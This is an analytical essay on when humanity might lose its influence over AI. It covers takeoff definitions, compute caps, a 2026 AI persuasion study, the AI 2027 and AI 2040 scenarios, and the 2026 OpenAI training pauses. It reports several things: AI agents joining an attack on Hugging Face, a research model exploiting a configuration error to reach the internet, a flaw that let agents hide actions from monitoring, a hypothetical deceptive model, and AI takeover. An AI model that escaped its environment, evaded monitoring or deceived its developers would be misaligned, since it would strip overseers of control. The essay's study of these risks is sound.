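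- **Narrow AI that outpaces safety work.** Many limited AI systems spread through the economy and start a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques do, and they make so much money that the opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome.
- **Persuasion tools that ruin public reasoning.** AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools, and politics becomes so tribal that neither governments nor AI companies will take the risk seriously. The people who work on AI risk might also become worse at finding the truth.

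These examples involve very different amounts of AI progress. Only the unreleased agent is superhuman, and persuasion tools could do their damage long before AI reached Davidson's 20% mark. Even an accurate forecast of when human-level AI will arrive therefore doesn't give the date of the point of no return.

### Why economic growth may be a late signal

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued against measuring takeoff by world output, as Christiano's definition does. He reasoned that AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but he isn't confident.

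AI could cause a point of no return before it speeds up the whole economy, partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces before it can have that economic effect, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant strategist. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. If the price fell by a factor of three each year, it would take almost five years to reach $50 an hour, and the system could influence politics all that time.

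Economic growth also requires people to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Political and military change can be quicker. For example, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An unaligned AI might not even need to seize power if it could convince decision makers that the existing safety method had worked and that the critics were too cautious. Plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already.

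Strong AI could also exist without affecting growth if governments keep it off the market. Rival powers might hoard their best systems, as in a cold war. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the possibility that regulation will keep even very capable AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent for a point of no return. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. But growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which would shrink those 150 years to between 1.5 and 15. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy because it has no clear counterpart to a failure of alignment.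 He also takes one of Christiano's objections to it seriously.

Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first. He argues that AI products take much less time to develop than older technologies did, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. AI revenue has grown rapidly, which supports his claim that deployment can be fast. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were bringing in $105–135 billion a year by September 2026, only about 0.1% of world output. A change that small would barely show up in growth figures, even though AI agents can already break into companies' computer systems.

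Kokotajlo proposed to define takeoff speed by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that:

- smaller failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one
- the important AI systems are diverse, not copies of a single model
- many more people are worried about AI
- many projects share in AI progress
- the world has already become strange, with many important things happening quickly.

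The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. If firms take years to deploy new AI, growth might jump from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition but slow by Kokotajlo's if people had years of warnings and many competing systems. In another case, a government might requisition the country's largest computing centres and build the $10,000-an-hour system in one secretive project. If that system quickly neutralised its opponents but transformed the economy only gradually, takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Kokotajlo's.

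Kokotajlo's definition is closer to what matters for safety than one based on economic output, but it is much harder to apply. Statistical agencies publish figures for economic output, while people who disagree about AI will also disagree about whether an incident counts as a small failure that people could learn from.

### Whether there is such a point at all

A critic of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The critic's example is a dropped 1 kg ball, whose momentum rises by 9.8 kg·m/s every second. If the only way to stop it is a net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s, the last chance to catch it comes after 5 seconds. With a net twice as strong, the last chance comes after 10 seconds. Because the point of no return depends on the net, nobody can use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

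The point of no return also depends on the policy. Suppose superhuman AI would arrive in January 2030 unless someone intervened. Work on a treaty that took three years to negotiate and put into effect would have to start by January 2027, but an emergency order that took three months could wait until October 2029. Someone who says it will be too late in 2027 may only mean too late for a treaty.

Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return depends on people's options. He replied that he had defined it for a particular "we", a group that has some influence but could lose much of it, and that most readers would have understood this.

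The critic also doubted that anyone could identify a useful date, because people lose influence continuously. The critic argued that someone pessimistic about alignment should think most of the chances have already gone. Some were lost when OpenAI started, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo says in his essay that the loss may be gradual and may have begun years ago, but the critic thought this should have been his main point. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so past losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of today's influence is gone.

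If influence declines steadily, this answer gives a date that keeps moving later. A group whose influence halves every two years will have lost 90% of its present influence in 6.6 years. If the group asks again two years later, the answer is still 6.6 years, because it now measures the loss from a lower level. The date stays fixed only if influence drops sharply at some time, for example when a developer deploys a system that nobody can switch off. The term "point of no return" is therefore most useful as an approximate name for a steep drop in influence. One reader of the GDP essay suggested replacing the date with a distribution and looking for the period in which the chance of catastrophe rises fastest.

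Influence over AI can also grow with time. Researchers today are trying to shape systems that don't exist yet, and in a few years they will know much more about which problems are real. A safety technique developed on the models of 2028 might be worth several developed now. Acting as early as possible is therefore not always best, even if fewer options remain over time.

### Testing the persuasion scenario

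The idea that AI could persuade better than people was speculative when Kokotajlo wrote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested it in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

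| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

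The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage disappeared. Messages with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

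In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If AI's effect faded at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months.

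The results support the part of Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI can out-argue skilled people while still falling short of human level elsewhere. They provide much less support for the idea that AI would do lasting damage to public reasoning. A campaign would have to reach people repeatedly, and few people would spend a quarter of an hour in a text debate with a stranger outside a paid study. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. In a 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo worried about a chatbot with 100 million users that secretly promoted its owner's political views.

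The scenario also requires one side to have much better tools than the other. If AI strengthens every faction's arguments equally, the effects may largely cancel out. People could even become better informed if the claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies might still gain power, because they decide which positions their models promote.

Public debate about AI in 2026 doesn't look much like the scenario so far. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. That would be surprising if persuasion tools had already made it impossible to discuss the risk.

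### How takeoff speed moves the point

A fast takeoff makes it more likely that the point of no return comes before visible economic change. Suppose firms need three years to deploy new AI widely enough to affect world output. If it takes ten years to get from AI that could speed up the economy to superhuman AI, growth is noticeably faster for about seven years before superhuman AI arrives. If it takes one year, superhuman AI arrives two years before growth speeds up, and a government that waited for the growth figures would act too late.

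Misplaced confidence that takeoff will be slow could itself lead people past the point of no return. In an online discussion, one forecaster imagined a company that has built a model the size of a human brain. Critics warn that the model may be deceiving its developers and could take over the world. The company replies that progress has been gradual, that no smaller system has caused serious harm, and that any problem will therefore be mild, so it releases the model. Another participant found this quite likely and said he would probably make a similar argument, since earlier tenfold increases in scale had never made so much difference.

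A slow takeoff gives people more time, but it doesn't guarantee that they keep their influence. AI companies become richer during those years, and more of the economy comes to depend on their products. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it plausible that by 2028 these companies will spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its military. Companies of that size could lobby very effectively against limits. Voters would also find them hard to ignore, which is why the same forecasters think AI may dominate the 2028 presidential election.

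### How training scale moves the point

If human-level AI takes a lot of computing to train, few organizations can build it, and governments can restrict the computing they need. If it needed 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, the middle figure between Davidson's estimate and Kokotajlo's, training it would occupy about 110 million H100 chips for a year. Nobody could hide that many chips, and only a few companies or governments could pay for them. Kokotajlo's 2021 estimate, converted to 2026 algorithms, is about 32,000 H100s for a year, which many companies could afford. If Byrnes's guess is right, 32 chips could train it in less than three weeks, and no limit on computing could prevent that.

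The number of developers matters most in the scenario where others soon copy an unaligned system. One cautious developer can't prevent a catastrophe if twenty others are a few months behind, but three developers might agree to wait. Having few developers is also dangerous, because whoever controls them could gain enormous power. Kokotajlo ranks this concentration of power just below loss of control in his list of problems with superhuman AI.

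The simplest restriction is a cap on the compute that anyone may use for a training run. Better algorithms erode such a cap, because they lower the requirement while the cap stays where it is. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and the cap is 1,000 times below the requirement, the requirement falls to the level of the cap after:

years = log 1,000 / log g

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the cap no longer prevents human-level AI |
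|---|---|
| 1.5x | 17 |
| 3x | 6.3 |
| 6x | 3.9 |
| 60x | 1.7 |

Estimates of recent progress are about 3x a year or higher. If AI made software research 3.7 times as fast, a gain of 3x a year would become 60x a year. So the research feedback loop affects how long a cap lasts as well as how long takeoff lasts.

The 1.5x row uses the rate Gundlach and others estimated for small-scale training, since a cap that kept runs small could slow the erosion. Developers could still make existing models more capable through post-training or by having them generate more reasoning before answering.

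Regulators could keep the margin constant by lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the cap would have to fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. A cap that started at 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandth of the middle requirement, would end up at about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and a few dozen chips could complete a training run of that size in a few weeks. A cap can therefore add a few years of delay fairly easily, but enforcing it for much longer would mean monitoring small clusters of ordinary chips.

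Any slowdown that lets the stock of chips keep growing also creates a compute overhang. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times the compute would probably make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the compute about ten times as fast. If getting from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI would have taken a year at the start of an agreement, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times as many chips. At the recent growth rate of 2.6x a year, world computing capacity would grow a hundredfold in under five years. If the agreement collapsed after that, there could be less time to respond than if it had never been made.

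### Where forecasters have placed it

Few people have tried to date the point of no return directly. In a 2023 online discussion of AI timelines, one commenter said that if transformative AI was four years away, they didn't expect AI to have automated much of the economy before the point of no return. They expected developers to put 10 million AI workers into AI research rather than other jobs, with each improvement speeding up the next. The commenter was replying to an argument that the world would have too few chips to simulate a whole workforce by then. Automating AI research takes far fewer AI workers, so the shortage may delay economic growth without delaying the point of no return.

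The scenario *AI 2027* places something close to a point of no return in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials learns that the newest AI system may be working against its developers. The committee has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story has a different ending for each choice. If the committee keeps using it, AI takes over by 2030 and people die out. If the committee slows down, people survive, but a small group ends up with most of the power. When the committee meets, AI has already taken some jobs but has not yet transformed physical industry.

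The 2027 date was roughly the authors' median forecast for when AI would overtake people at all tasks, though they thought progress during that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The choice itself is partly a storytelling device. A real company might make many smaller decisions, and nobody would know which one was the last that mattered.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a recommendation instead of a forecast. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superhuman AI until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. That default date is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Kokotajlo expects superhuman AI sooner. The scenario sets out five policies that a president might choose from, in order of speed:

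| Plan | Policy |
|---|---|
| D | Race as fast as possible |
| C | Slow down by a few months, using up part of the American lead over China |
| B | Slow down and also hold China back, by export controls or sabotage |
| A | Agree with China on a slowdown that both sides can verify |
| S | Stop development altogether |

Each plan has its own deadline, as the example of the net implies. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, so Plan C can't provide a longer delay than that. Plan A could provide ten years, but takes much longer to set up. Countries would have to send new chips to monitored data centres and publish the research done there. To deal with the overhang, Plan A also calls for both sides to destroy the data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down.

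A reader of the announcement objected that politicians might never connect AI with competition against China in the way the plan requires. The reader also argued that if AI companies became that unpopular, a government could take them over, an option the scenario leaves out. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely.

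### Forecasts and appeals

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned of an AI disaster that he expects the world to recover from. He said that an AI "Chernobyl" could come by the end of 2027, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on his interview with the Guardian. His examples were a worldwide power cut and a hack that stopped the global payment system for a week. He expected leaders to finally take AI seriously afterwards. If he is right, such a disaster would increase people's influence over AI, which is the opposite of what happens at a point of no return.

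In a talk in Toronto, Christiano said there was a high risk of losing control of AI within three years and a real risk of it within 6 to 12 months, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. This Bulgarian article relies on a Daily Mail report and gives no numerical probabilities. Hinton said he had expected such dangers in about ten years until he heard Christiano's forecast, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

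Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects such forecasts. According to a 2026 report in Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language newspaper, he called Hinton's predictions wrong and harmful, and said that Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction in the coming decades has no basis in research. Hinton replied that he was describing a serious risk, not predicting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but he is right that nobody has derived the figure from data. Hinton's reply is also reasonable, since a rough estimate can be enough to justify caution.

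Many of the September 2026 statements were appeals for action. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes a paper in which Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act, warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called recent security incidents a preview of losing control of AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants treaties and safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

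An appeal only makes sense if its author believes that people can still change the outcome. So these statements are evidence that some well-informed people think the point of no return hasn't passed, but they aren't evidence about when it will. People who want others to act also have a reason to make the deadline sound close. A usable forecast would name the group, list the actions still open to it, and give a probability for each date, and none of these public statements does all three.

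### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hinton compared the summer's incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The incidents fit Kokotajlo's idea of smaller failures that people can learn from, and several pauses followed.

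*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered one kind of reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, though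 it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training at short notice and will sometimes do so after an incident, even when it is competing for customers. They are evidence against the most pessimistic version of Kokotajlo's scenario about narrow AI, in which commercial pressure has already made any slowdown impossible. Outside organisations also had some influence. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

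But even if OpenAI had stopped all its work during both pauses, it would have lost less than four weeks. At a growth rate of 10.7x a year, effective compute increases by only about 18% in that time, a tiny part of the gap between today's largest training runs and Davidson's estimate of the training requirement. AI 2040, by comparison, calls for a ten-year delay.

The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and resume. No government ordered the pauses, and they don't show that one could have. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified this. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it was safe to continue.

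It is also unclear how much a company would give up to stay safe. The incidents had embarrassed OpenAI in public, and better security was in its own interest. A company would face a harder test if it was a month ahead of a rival and found a problem that only its staff knew about and that had no quick fix. If it then paused for months, or if a government ordered a pause and inspectors checked it, that would be much stronger evidence that people still had the influence they needed.
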